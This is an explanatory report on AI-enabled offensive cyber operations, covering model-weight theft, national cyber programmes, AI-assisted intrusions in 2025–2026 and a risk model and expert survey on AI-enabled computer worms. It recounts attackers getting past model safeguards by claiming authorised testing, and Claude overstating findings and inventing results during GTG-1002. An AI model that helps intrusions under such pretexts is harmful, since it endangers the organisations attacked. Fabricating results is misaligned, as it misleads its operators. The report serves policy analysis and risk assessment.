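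The advantage of stolen weights is still temporary, because other models improve. If open-weight models match the best closed ones after four to seven months, someone who steals a closed model on the day of its release has an edge over the public for that long. Stealing it three months later gives an edge of one to four months, and stealing it before release would give a longer one. These figures assume that the lag stays the same.

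A stolen model stops giving the thief an advantage once anyone can download a comparable one. An exploit for a flaw that nobody else knows about can stay valuable for longer. EternalBlue was reportedly useful to the NSA for more than five years, whereas an AI model from five years ago would not interest a hacker today. But as more people search the same software with capable models, flaws will probably stay secret for less time.

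The large size of model weights gives them some protection against theft. Itkin and Cohen remark that moving a stolen cyber weapon to another continent can be as simple as sending an email. A model as large as Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which would take a little over six hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. GLM-5.3 would take about 43 minutes. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying the larger model would take 26 days, and the owner's security staff would have a fair chance of noticing. The limit would not stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive.

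A thief also needs hardware to run the model. An exploit runs from a laptop, while even GLM-5.3 needs chips worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Thieves could rent computers instead, though the provider might notice them. These costs exclude lone hackers and small gangs, but not states or the richest criminal groups.

A leak is therefore most dangerous when the model is much more capable than any free one and someone publishes the weights. Every government and well-funded gang then gains the ability at once, as they did with EternalBlue, and no fix is ready. If a single foreign intelligence service steals the weights and keeps them secret, the effect is closer to the Buckeye case, because one additional state can write its own exploits.

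### How well developers guard their weights

The clearest public example of leaked model weights involved no hacking. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers only, and about a week later somebody posted a way to download them on a public forum. Meta had shared the models fairly widely and one leaker was enough, so the case shows little about how well companies protect models they don't intend to share.

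In July 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought together about fifty people from government, universities and industry to discuss AI and cyber risk. Participants thought many leading AI companies protected their model weights more like a university or start-up than the owner of a national secret. They worried that intruders could stay inside a network for a long time, and that companies might learn of a breach only afterwards or from someone else. Some wanted governments to treat the strongest models like other high-consequence technologies, with vetted staff and tighter control over purchases and buildings.

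These are impressions from one meeting, paid for by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. They predate Mythos Preview by nine months, and the companies have since had strong reasons to improve. The account still fits the report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. People who get into a model's service can use the model while their access lasts, but that access doesn't give them the weights.

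In a background paper for the meeting, Hamza Chaudry of the Future of Life Institute summarises a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, which identified 38 ways to steal or compromise a model's weights. For example, an employee might copy the files, hackers might break into the company's cloud storage, or a supplier's software might contain a back door. The study divides attackers into five levels, from amateurs to the best intelligence services. Chaudry adds that stealing a model costs orders of magnitude less than training one, so the incentive to steal grows as models become more expensive.

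The recommended defences are mostly familiar. Chaudry suggests that developers give very few people access to the weights, require a second person to approve any export, keep the machines off the open internet, and log every time someone reads the files. A newer measure is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area of the chip, so even an intruder who controlled the operating system couldn't read them. In 2025 this worked for single racks of computers but was hard to extend to the large clusters that train leading models.

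Rules of this kind would have made the Trenchant thefts harder, but perhaps not impossible. A general manager may be one of the people who approve exports, and two-person approval works only if the other approver is willing to question the boss.

### Would national programmes guard theirs better?

Governments have some advantages over companies in protecting a model. A cyber command doesn't need to sell access to its model, so it can run the model on a network with no outside connection and admit only staff with security clearances. Anthropic has to serve customers all over the world, and someone could use any account to try to steal or distill its model. Governments also have long practice in guarding ciphers and weapons designs.

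But the NSA had all of these advantages, with more money and experience than almost any other agency, and it still lost much of its collection of tools. A newer programme is unlikely to keep its secrets better. Many newer programmes would also depend on consortia of companies, as South Korea's and Britain's do. Consortia pool money and talent well, but each member adds employees and networks to monitor.

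Theft of most national models would matter little in practice, because thieves could download a better open model. A thief who wanted the best hacking model would target OpenAI or Anthropic, or perhaps a Chinese laboratory's unreleased work. A national model would be worth stealing if a state had trained an open model well beyond its public version, but the thief would gain only the added capability.

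The exploits a state finds with its model may be a more attractive target than the model itself. A cyber command that once had three good exploits might collect hundreds with a model like GLM-5.3. The files would be small, easy to carry and usable without special hardware. The NSA has lost exploits from its own collection, and a smaller agency could soon have a collection of comparable size without the NSA's experience in protecting it.

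Another government might also handle a theft worse than the NSA did. Microsoft fixed the flaw a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, probably because the NSA had told it about the flaw. Another government might not notice the theft, or might hesitate to tell an American company that it had been keeping flaws in the company's products secret. If it said nothing, the exploits would still be zero-days when they leaked, and software makers would have to start writing fixes after the attacks had begun.

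## How much know-how a model passes on

Someone who steals an agency's exploits doesn't get the people who know how to use them. Max Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, argues in the book *No Shortcuts* (2022) that a shortage of such people holds most states back more than a shortage of exploits. More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, but most of these forces run few or no operations. Nakayama's review *No shortcuts* (2023) lists China, Russia, the United States, Iran and North Korea among the exceptions. If Smeets is right, a model that only wrote exploits would add few new attackers, but one that also did the work of the missing people could add many.

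### What a cyber force needs besides exploits

In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) divides a cyber force into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. People matter most. Technical staff find flaws, write and test software, and run the operation. Others register accounts or buy tools from private companies. Strategists decide what an attack should achieve, lawyers review it, and "targeteers" propose targets and estimate the harm to bystanders. Analysts who know the target's country predict how its staff will react. Some operations also need a spy on site. For Stuxnet, a Dutch mole posing as a mechanic helped the United States and Israel collect information about the Iranian centrifuges.

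In *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, a Hear This Idea interview from before the current generation of models, Smeets calls exploits perhaps the least important part of a cyber capability. He says most military cyber operations use flaws the software's maker already knows about. Rob Joyce, who once led the NSA's hacking unit, has said that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without zero-days (flaws unknown to the maker). The Russian group Sandworm used a known flaw in Siemens equipment when it cut power to part of Ukraine in December 2016.

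The tools are programs that keep the intruder's access open, move through the network, and copy or destroy data. Infrastructure includes the servers and web addresses that attackers use to run an operation and usually abandon if it fails. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on these to target people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. Other infrastructure lasts for years. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, keeps a database of computers used by network engineers around the world, because those engineers have access to many other systems.

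A force also needs somewhere to test its tools. The security expert Dan Geer thinks finding a flaw is easier than knowing what a tool will meet on the target's network and how to cope with it. Many European governments have spent a few million on cyber ranges where their hackers can practise, while the US Army is investing about a billion, which buys much closer copies of real networks. Even a good range is a poor substitute for experience. Sandworm got better at attacking power grids by attacking Ukraine's, whereas some units in NATO countries have never carried out a destructive operation.

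The law is one reason for their inexperience. The Dutch and German cyber commands need a mandate from parliament to attack, so in peacetime their best hackers have little to do and may leave for a company or a spy agency. Armies also like predictable routines, which suit hackers poorly because hacking depends on doing the unexpected.

How much of this a state needs depends on the attack. Smeets compares two ways of stealing a handbag from a car. A thief with a hammer can walk down a dark street until he sees a bag on a seat. Stealing a bag from one particular moving car at two in the afternoon requires knowing its route and planning how to stop it. Similarly, someone who has taken one hacking course can attack whoever happens to be vulnerable, but shutting down a chosen power grid at a chosen hour takes most of the people and equipment on Smeets's list. American University's *No Shortcuts*,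 another review of the book, says that governments under stronger legal and moral constraints tend to choose targeted attacks, which also take careful work to limit damage to others.

A lack of know-how therefore protects the world much better against precise attacks than against careless ones. The two major worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, were careless attacks, and Smeets accepts that they would probably have spread much less without the leaked American tools. For attacks of that kind, exploits may be scarcer than know-how.

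### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into documents and computer files. For example, an experienced intruder might see a server full of unprotected passwords, suspect a trap and leave, without being able to give a rule for when to be suspicious.

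MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit knowledge is crucial to building the bomb. Physicists on the Manhattan Project expected the design to be simple once they had the plutonium or uranium. According to The Independent, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if all design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become "uninvented". A later government could read the old documents but would have to rediscover part of the craft.

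However, in the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified material, and they produced a credible design, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They didn't have to build it, though, and Los Alamos had needed most of its staff for building. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what else a state needs, including processing plants, a test site and institutions able to manage a huge construction project.

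Hacking requires no scarce material like uranium, and someone attacking ordinary software can try an idea on a copy, see it fail and try another within a minute. The need for hands-on experience should therefore slow the spread of hacking skill less than it slows the spread of nuclear weapons, except in attacks on industrial plants, where a realistic copy to practice on is expensive.

A trained model doesn't fit either half of the definition. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 good at hacking partly by having it practise, much as a person would. Nobody can read that skill in the weights, but anyone can copy the weights. Skill of this kind used to spread only as fast as people could train one another or change jobs, and some of it can now be downloaded. The copy also doesn't lose its skill over time, whereas Smeets doubts that a human unit could repeat a difficult operation ten years later, even with the same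 members.

### How know-how moved before the models

The United Arab Emirates got much of its hacking skill by hiring people. In 2019 the Reuters journalists Christopher Bing and Joel Schectman revealed Project Raven, in which more than a dozen former American intelligence staff helped the Emirates spy on militants, other governments, journalists and human rights activists. The Americans worked first for a Maryland contractor and later for an Emirati company, DarkMatter. They looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems and found or wrote the attack software. An Emirati usually launched the attack so that the Americans could deny having done so.

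Raven also had Karma, a purchased tool that could break into an iPhone once an operator entered the owner's phone number or email address. By the end of 2017, Apple's updates had made Karma much less useful. The team could carry on because its people knew how to find another way in. In 2021, three of the Americans agreed to pay a total of nearly $1.7 million to settle US criminal charges over their work for the Emirates.

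Most governments have taken the simpler course of buying finished tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in 2023 that at least 80 countries had bought commercial hacking software over the previous decade. A government that buys a spyware system such as Pegasus gets exploits, tools, servers and technical support, so it needs little skill of its own. But the seller chooses which kinds of target the product works on and can refuse to renew the contract.

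Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to restrain this market. It brings together governments, companies and campaigners, and in April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice in which states promise to control exports, buy responsibly and supervise their own use of such tools. One weakness is that a state that wants to misuse spyware need not sign. Open-weight models add another, because the process works through sellers and customers, and a cyber command can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and build its own tools without buying any.

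### GTG-1002

In September 2025, Anthropic detected the first well-documented case of a state-backed group handing most of its hacking to a model. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state with high confidence. The group built software that split the operation into small tasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude explored the networks of about thirty organisations, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved between machines, sorted the stolen data and wrote reports on its progress.

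Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions in each attack, such as approving the move from exploration to exploitation. That percentage measures the amount of work and gives little indication of which part was hardest. People chose the thirty organisations, built the software and found a story that got past Claude's safeguards, and the campaign would have failed without any one of these.

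Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, independent analysts noted that the group's tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source, and that the volume and coordination of the work were new. Outsiders must take much of the story on trust because Anthropic published few technical details that other companies could use to confirm it.

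The government behind GTG-1002 already had capable hackers, so the case shows that a skilled group can do more with the same staff, but not what an unskilled group could do.

### Suspected state use in 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could say only that groups associated with states were using AI tools to assist their operations, according to AI companies' own analyses. Evidence since then is more detailed, but the link to a government is usually weaker than it was for GTG-1002.

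In June the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, attack scripts and the operators' logs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the hackers used Claude Code and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro to help them get round defences, rework exploits and write phishing pages to steal passwords. The hackers stole employee data from a Thai government system and broke into the Afghan government's system for citizens' complaints. They also attacked a chemical manufacturer and a telecoms firm in Taiwan, and financial companies on three continents. Spies typically target governments and defence suppliers, but the attack on a payment platform would also suit thieves.

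The best-documented case is a series of attacks in July that Taiwan disclosed in August. The Israeli company Dream recovered 1,395 files that the attackers' AI agents had produced over about four days. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that up to eight agents worked at once, in 12 waves, and that they compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. When an attack failed, the agents searched vulnerability databases and published research for alternatives, scored them by their chance of success, and moved on to the most promising. Separate agents rechecked each finding before the system accepted it, a task for which GTG-1002's operators had needed people less than a year earlier.

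The attackers got in through exposed test pages, a sign-on system without a second check, and passwords guessable from employee numbers. They used no zero-days. They built their system from public models and open-source agent software, and told the models that the work was authorised testing.

Accounts differ on how far the agents got and how independently they worked. Lagonsin writes that the operation moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Blanchard and Satter's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports only that the agents scanned the nuclear agency for weaknesses. Dream says the agents did not need step-by-step human direction, but Taiwan's digital ministry found a mix of manual hacking and AI agents, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). Cris Thomas,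 a security specialist, told Blanchard and Satter that a capable operator had chosen the target and set the goal.

Dream sells security to governments, so it has a commercial reason to stress how independently the agents acted. One of its founders also co-founded the company that makes the Pegasus spyware. The ministry had a reason to play the incident down. Neither blamed a government. Dream inferred from the language in the files that the operator spoke Chinese, and the ministry said only that the attack came from overseas.

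On 4 December the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaking into several American agencies with an AI tool called Artex. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) names the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. Artex can automate attacks and lets hackers move quickly from one organisation to the next, according to *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (AsiaOne, 2026). China routinely denies such accusations. The officials' statements to a newspaper are weaker evidence of how much the tool did by itself than the files recovered in the Taiwanese case. But if the officials are right, AI-assisted hackers have now reached some of the best-defended organisations in the world.

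Criminals work in much the same way. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes two campaigns against governments and financial organisations in Latin America in which AI agents worked from the first break-in to the theft of data. The operators of such campaigns may have no state training, so these attacks are better evidence that the skill has spread than another success by China's hackers would be.

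Public cases probably give a distorted picture, because investigators learn most from careless attackers. Careful groups may be using better methods that nobody has found. Nearly all the damage in these cases was theft, so they are also poor evidence of what a state could do if it wanted to destroy something.

### Which of these needs a model meets

Models can already provide many of the exploits and tools that attackers need. They can write exploits, adapt public ones, and write the scripts an intruder uses to move through a network. They can also do part of the work of several kinds of specialist. Smeets thinks AI has helped criminals most in understanding what they steal, because a gang can now quickly sort gigabytes of documents in a language none of its members reads. A spy agency could use a model in the same way and hire fewer translators and analysts.

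The evidence supports the claim that AI models have reduced the number of people needed to break into poorly protected office networks. Amir Becker, an executive at Dream, drew a broader conclusion from Taiwan: "The limit on an operation like this used to be people." But the agents there found predictable passwords and exposed test pages, which a competent human team would also have found, though more slowly. It remains unclear how much skill the person in charge needs, as it does for the penetration testers who scored higher when they had an AI agent.

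A model helps less with infrastructure. It can write the code for a control server, but someone still has to rent the server under a name that investigators won't trace. A model also can't supply the layout of a power station it has no data on. To test Stuxnet, the United States and Israel rebuilt part of the Iranian plant with centrifuges that had belonged to Libya. A state without such a copy would have to rely on the model's prediction of how the equipment would react. AI-assisted spying might reduce this problem, because agents that break into energy companies could collect the plans. This is an inference, and the published accounts contain no evidence that the hackers in Taiwan were preparing sabotage.

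Models help a cyber force least with organisation, which could be dangerous. Lawyers, testers and targeteers help a force hit the right target and sometimes call off an attack, but they don't help it break in. A government with a small staff and a capable model could therefore attack without them. Its operations would then be more likely to spread beyond the target, as NotPetya did when it damaged even Russian organisations. A new cyber command may use a model less effectively than an experienced one, but more recklessly.

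A model lets a state without skilled hackers steal from weakly defended networks and, if the exploits are good enough, cause indiscriminate destruction. Precise sabotage of industrial equipment still seems to require engineers, detailed plans and somewhere to rehearse the attack.

### What a national programme leaves behind

Some critics of national models worry less about the finished model than about its by-products: trained people, datasets, test ranges and attack methods that someone could later misuse. There is no public case of a person taking offensive know-how from a national AI programme and using it in an attack. Their argument rests instead on older cases such as Project Raven and on what such programmes must produce to work.

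The concern that staff will take know-how elsewhere has the most support. Raven's staff carried skills from one government to another, and an engineer who had learned to train a model on hacking tasks could do the same. With that skill, a small team could improve an open-weight model beyond the public version. But Z.ai, Moonshot and the American companies also train such engineers, and in larger numbers than most governments could. Most staff on national programmes work on language, data centres or public services and learn nothing about attacks.

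The danger from a dataset depends on its contents. A collection of old flaws and their fixes would add little to what is already public. If a government trained its model on records of unfixed weaknesses in its own ministries and power stations, a thief could use the dataset as a list of places to attack. South Korea wants its model to protect national systems, so it will have to decide how much of this information to show the developers.

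Test ranges may be the by-product most useful to a saboteur. A copy of a power company's network that lets defenders practise would also let an attacker rehearse. Realistic copies are among the few things a model can't supply, so a state that builds one for defence should guard it as closely as the model. It is unknown how many programmes plan ranges that detailed. A simulated office network like those in AISI's tests would help a saboteur much less.

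Attack methods are already spreading without national programmes, partly through ordinary publication. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), published in the US Army journal *The Cyber Defense Review*, sets out a research agenda on agents that "plan, sequence, and execute complex tasks" in attack and defence. Anyone can read it, though it lists research problems rather than working methods.

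Attackers have exposed their working methods through carelessness, as with the servers in Hong Kong and the files from Taiwan. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) describes another case, in which a criminal's DeepSeek-based setup broke into three organisations and then exposed its owner's files. Agents write down their plans, failed attempts and reasons for changing course, while human hackers keep much of this in their heads. Someone who found these records could learn how the operation worked and perhaps run a modified version of it. So far, security researchers have found the records in the known cases, and there is no evidence that another attacker has reused them.

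A model's discovery can sometimes be dangerous on its own, because people could share it and anyone who understood it might be able to use it without the model. In early December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their models' discoveries about weaknesses in cryptography, which the US National Security Agency called a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate one. The restriction depends on the companies' security. AsiaOne cites a Financial Times report that, according to security reviews, both companies' models remain vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that the reviewers, from the research organisation RAND, had not had access to its systems.

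## How bad an attack could be: data-destroying worms

The AI-assisted break-ins of 2025 and 2026 mostly ended in theft, and the intruders had to get into each organisation separately. A worm can spread from one organisation to the next by itself. WannaCry and NotPetya were plausibly the most expensive cyberattacks on record. If cyber-capable models can write exploits as good as the leaked ones those worms used, more people could release worms like them. Halstead and Righetti have made one of the few public attempts to quantify the damage that would add.

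### How one exploit reaches hundreds of thousands of machines

A worm on the freight company's server would break into other vulnerable servers in the same way, and its copies would do the same from there. The attacker has to buy or develop the exploit only once, and each further victim takes no further work. If the number of infected machines doubles every hour, one machine becomes about a thousand after ten hours and about a million after twenty.

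WannaCry infections doubled roughly every 1.2 hours. Each infected computer searched its own network and random internet addresses for Windows machines with a file-sharing flaw, and broke into them with the leaked NSA exploit EternalBlue, without their users having to do anything. The worm then encrypted the victim's files and demanded a ransom. After about seven hours it had infected some 230,000 computers.

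WannaCry slowed down because of a quirk in its own code. Before encrypting anything, it tried to load a web page at a gibberish address, and it stopped if it succeeded. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address and registered it for a small fee, so on most newly infected machines the worm found the page and encrypted nothing. It is unclear why the North Korean developers included this kill switch. Hutchins suspects that the worm escaped before they had finished it. The payment system was also faulty, and the attackers received only about $250,000 in ransom.

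Russian hackers spread NotPetya by breaking into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that about 80% of Ukrainian firms used. The worm moved only within networks, not across the wider internet, so it could reach only organisations with some connection to a computer running M.E.Doc. Inside a network it was harder to stop than WannaCry. Where Microsoft's fix blocked its exploits, it collected passwords from the memory of machines it had already infected and used them to log in to others, so one computer without the fix could endanger a company that had updated all the rest. The shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Ukraine, and the worm reached its offices around the world.

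NotPetya also displayed a ransom note, but paying could not have recovered the files. It infected perhaps 670,000 machines, three-quarters of them in Ukraine. That count rests largely on the estimate of one anonymous expert who helped several large Ukrainian companies clean up after the attack.

### What the two worms cost

One careful study supports the usual estimate of about $10 billion in losses from NotPetya. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) started with eight large companies outside Ukraine, including Maersk, FedEx and the drug maker Merck, that together had reported $1.8 billion in losses. It then compared those companies' customers with similar firms that had no link to a victim. The customers' profits fell by an extra $7.3 billion, four times the direct loss, and customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. The total of $9.1 billion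 in 2017 dollars is about $12.4 billion today.

This estimate may be too high, because a customer who can't buy from Maersk may buy from a rival, whose gain offsets some of the loss, and because some victims only sold their goods a few months late. It may also be too low, because it leaves out governments and every Ukrainian company. Halstead and Righetti adjust for those omissions and get roughly $17 billion. When they start instead from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim about losses in his own country and scale it to other countries by income, they get $2.6 billion. The study's first version put the loss to customers at $15 billion, according to *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers of companies directly hit* (Roland 2020). So "about $10 billion" is a fair guide only to the order of magnitude.

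Nobody has studied WannaCry's global cost with comparable care. Halstead and Righetti reach their upper estimate of $4 billion by assuming that each infection cost about $17,000, as much as a NotPetya infection, although WannaCry did less damage to each machine. For their lower estimate of $1 billion, they extrapolate from about £6 million in losses at English hospitals to the world economy, and they say they have little confidence in the result.

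Damage estimates for earlier worms are much less reliable than those for 2017, which are at least open to inspection. Estimates given at a single congressional hearing for SoBig, a 2003 email worm, ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Many of the largest numbers came from Mi2g, a security consultancy that kept its method secret and had a commercial interest in alarming people.

### The $100 billion version

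Both worms could have done far more harm with modest changes. WannaCry's authors could have left out the kill switch, and NotPetya's could have let it spread across the internet. Either group could have struck before Microsoft released its fix. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case version in 2017 would have cost on the order of $100 billion, but their separate calculations give wildly different results:

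| Starting point | Assumption | Global damage |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry's growth | Doubling continues for 13 more hours, until it has hit all 400 million or so vulnerable computers | $3.9 trillion |
| Ukraine's losses | NotPetya costs every country 0.5% of GDP | $408 billion |
| Ukraine's ruined computers | NotPetya destroys 5% of the world's computers, at $500 each | $50 billion |

The report gives $25 billion for the last of these, but 5% of two billion computers at $500 each comes to $50 billion, and even that counts only the hardware.

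Damage estimates in the trillions are not credible. A worm spreads more slowly as it runs out of new computers to infect and as defenders install fixes and disconnect machines. Damage also grows more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the rest does much less further damage.

For that reason Halstead and Righetti rely more on scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019. Lloyd's imagined a ransomware worm that arrives by email and spreads through each victim's contacts and office network. In the mildest version, it encrypts about 30 million computers at 250,000 companies and costs $85 billion. In the most severe, it hits 613,000 companies, also deletes backups, and costs $193 billion. Cleaning up the machines accounts for only $8 billion of the $85 billion, and most of the rest is lost output. Lloyd's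 called the scenarios unlikely but plausible, and didn't fully explain how it calculated the effects on other companies.

A worm would spread less easily today. Windows 10 already resisted WannaCry in 2017, and modern security software detects when one computer suddenly contacts thousands of others. Halstead and Righetti therefore use a range of $10 billion to about $150 billion for the damage from a large worm now. The upper end is about ten times the largest loss on record, and it depends on a scenario and their judgement of how well defences would hold.

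### The risk model, step by step

The model in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* multiplies capability, willingness and damage. It does this separately for five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the strongest states, and splits capability into two parts: the chance that an attacker can write an elite exploit within a year, and the chance that someone who already has one can build the rest of the worm. These are the Halstead and Righetti medians before any help from better AI:

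| Attacker | Rough number | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 1 million | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Professional working alone | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% |
| Team of ten experienced hackers | 100–1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% |
| State-level team of 100 | 10–50 | 33% | 100% | 4% |
| State-level team of 1,000 | about 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% |

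Multiplying across a row gives the chance *p* that someone in that class attacks within the year. The model then combines the classes:

P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying together the five chances of not attacking gives the chance that nobody attacks. Subtracting this from one gives the chance of at least one attack, and multiplying that by the damage from one attack gives the expected damage. Adding the five chances of attack instead would count a year with two attackers twice.

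The medians in the table give about a 4% chance of such a worm each year, almost all of it from states. The two such worms between 2009 and 2025 imply a higher historical rate, about 13% a year, but both followed the same leak and came within seven weeks of each other, so they are closer to a single event.

If AI enabled a quarter of the lone professionals to write elite exploits and changed nothing else, the yearly chance would rise only to about 6%, because few of them could build the rest of the worm. If AI did that work too, the chance would be about 25%. The second case may be more realistic, because models that can write difficult exploits are generally good at programming. These are rough calculations that use only the median of each estimate. In Halstead and Righetti's simulation, which uses the full range of each estimate, the added damage is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

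Three simplifications affect that result. The model assumes that defenders gain nothing from the same AI, which makes the risk look larger. It counts only the first big worm, since imitators might make later ones more common or better security might make them rarer. It also treats everyone in a class as equally capable, which probably makes the risk look smaller. If a quarter of 10,000 hackers can write an elite exploit, the chance that at least one of those 2,500 can also finish the worm is much greater than the chance that one picked at random can. In hindsight, Halstead and Righetti would have preferred a separate term for the number of attackers.

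### Are elite exploits really the bottleneck?

The history of worms gives some reason to think that attacks are limited by access to exploits rather than by willingness to attack. Between 1998 and 2005, amateurs regularly released worms that infected huge numbers of computers. ILOVEYOU, which spread as an email attachment in 2000, reached about 50 million computers within ten days, and its author apparently wanted to show off. Email filters and automatic updates then made such attacks much harder. Amateurs were presumably still willing to release worms, but only attackers with far better tools could still succeed.

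Prices also suggest that the exploit a worm uses to spread is harder to develop than the code that encrypts or wipes files. Brokers now offer between $1 million and $7 million for an elite exploit, while criminals sell the encrypting or wiping code for about $1,000. NSA staff reportedly spent almost a year on the EternalBlue exploit.

But the Shadow Brokers published the exploits for anyone to use, and no lone hacker is known to have turned them into a worm as destructive as WannaCry before most users had installed the fix. Two states did, and one of them made serious mistakes. Among worms by unknown authors, EternalRocks came closest. It combined seven of the leaked tools about a month after the leak, but it had no destructive payload, and its author withdrew it after press attention. Building the rest of a worm is evidently hard enough to stop many people, though a model that can program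 could help with that too.

An attacker might also manage without an elite exploit. A worm could combine many weaker exploits for less common software, rely on people visiting an infected website, or use AI to find a new way into each machine. University of Toronto researchers built a prototype of the AI kind in 2026. It exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated company network in a week without human help, according to Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares* (2026). No single fix would stop it, because it doesn't depend on a single flaw. However, it ran in an isolated virtual environment, as Scientific American notes. A week is also slow compared with WannaCry's seven hours, so defenders would have much longer to notice and disconnect machines. Halstead and Righetti leave such worms out of their estimate, so their figures could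 be too low even if they are right about exploits.

### What the experts and forecasters expected

To check their own judgement, Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to run a small survey of experts on AI and cybersecurity and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents received about $700 each on average and a 16-page summary of the research that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts took part. A second wave in December 2025 and January 2026 again had 13 superforecasters, but only 4 experts. Both waves came before Mythos Preview.

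The survey asked respondents to imagine a finding called "Elite Exploit Uplift". At the end of 2025, a study shows that leading AI models enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to find a flaw and write an elite exploit for it in three months of full-time work. Respondents were to assume that anyone could download the models and that they had no safeguards. The first wave gave these median answers for 2026:

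| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, without uplift | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same chance, with uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-destroying worms, without uplift | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage, with uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion worm roughly tripled in both groups, and expected damage rose two- to fivefold.

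The survey's estimated increases are more trustworthy than its dollar amounts. Worms that caused at least $1 billion in damage cost only about $1 billion a year on average between 2009 and 2025, and Halstead and Righetti call the survey's much higher starting figures implausible. Estimates for extreme cases may explain part of the gap. The median respondent in each group gave about a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the average annual damage.

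Respondents attributed the jump mainly to the large number of lone hackers and their lack of restraint. Some added that less skilled attackers target their attacks poorly and could cause enormous damage by accident.

They disagreed most about mid-level attackers. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that at least one team of ten experienced hackers would be willing to release such a worm at 4%, the median expert at 60% and the median superforecaster at 90%. Estimates of states' willingness also differed widely, as did estimates of their ability. Some experts gave a state-level team of 100 a 1–5% chance of being able to write an elite exploit, while others put it above 50%. The second wave had only four experts, so one person changing their answer could move the median a long way. Some of the experts had commented on drafts of the report, and nobody could revise an answer after hearing the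 others' reasons.

### Safeguards and a four-month head start

The first wave also compared two precautions with simply publishing the weights of a model that can write elite exploits. Under one, the developer keeps the model closed and adds safeguards. Under the other, Microsoft, Apple, Google, Meta and three vetted groups of bug hunters get an unrestricted version four months before the developer publishes the weights.

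The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either precaution would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but estimates of how much varied widely. Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly the less skilled attackers. Skilled ones might get past them or steal the weights, and some respondents worried that thieves would then sell elite exploits as a service. Several doubted that four months was long enough, given how many flaws defenders might have to fix. Others pointed out that attackers could use the model for as long as they liked once it was public.

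Some organisations have since had something close to the head start, though nobody planned it. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and in August Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

### Has the imagined condition arrived?

In the survey, the median expert expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029 (2032 and 2030 in another passage of the report). Halstead and Righetti write that these forecasts "now appear conservative". In mid-2026 they didn't think the condition had been met, because nobody had publicly released a model as strong as Mythos without safeguards, but they found it hard to rule out that such a release would meet it.

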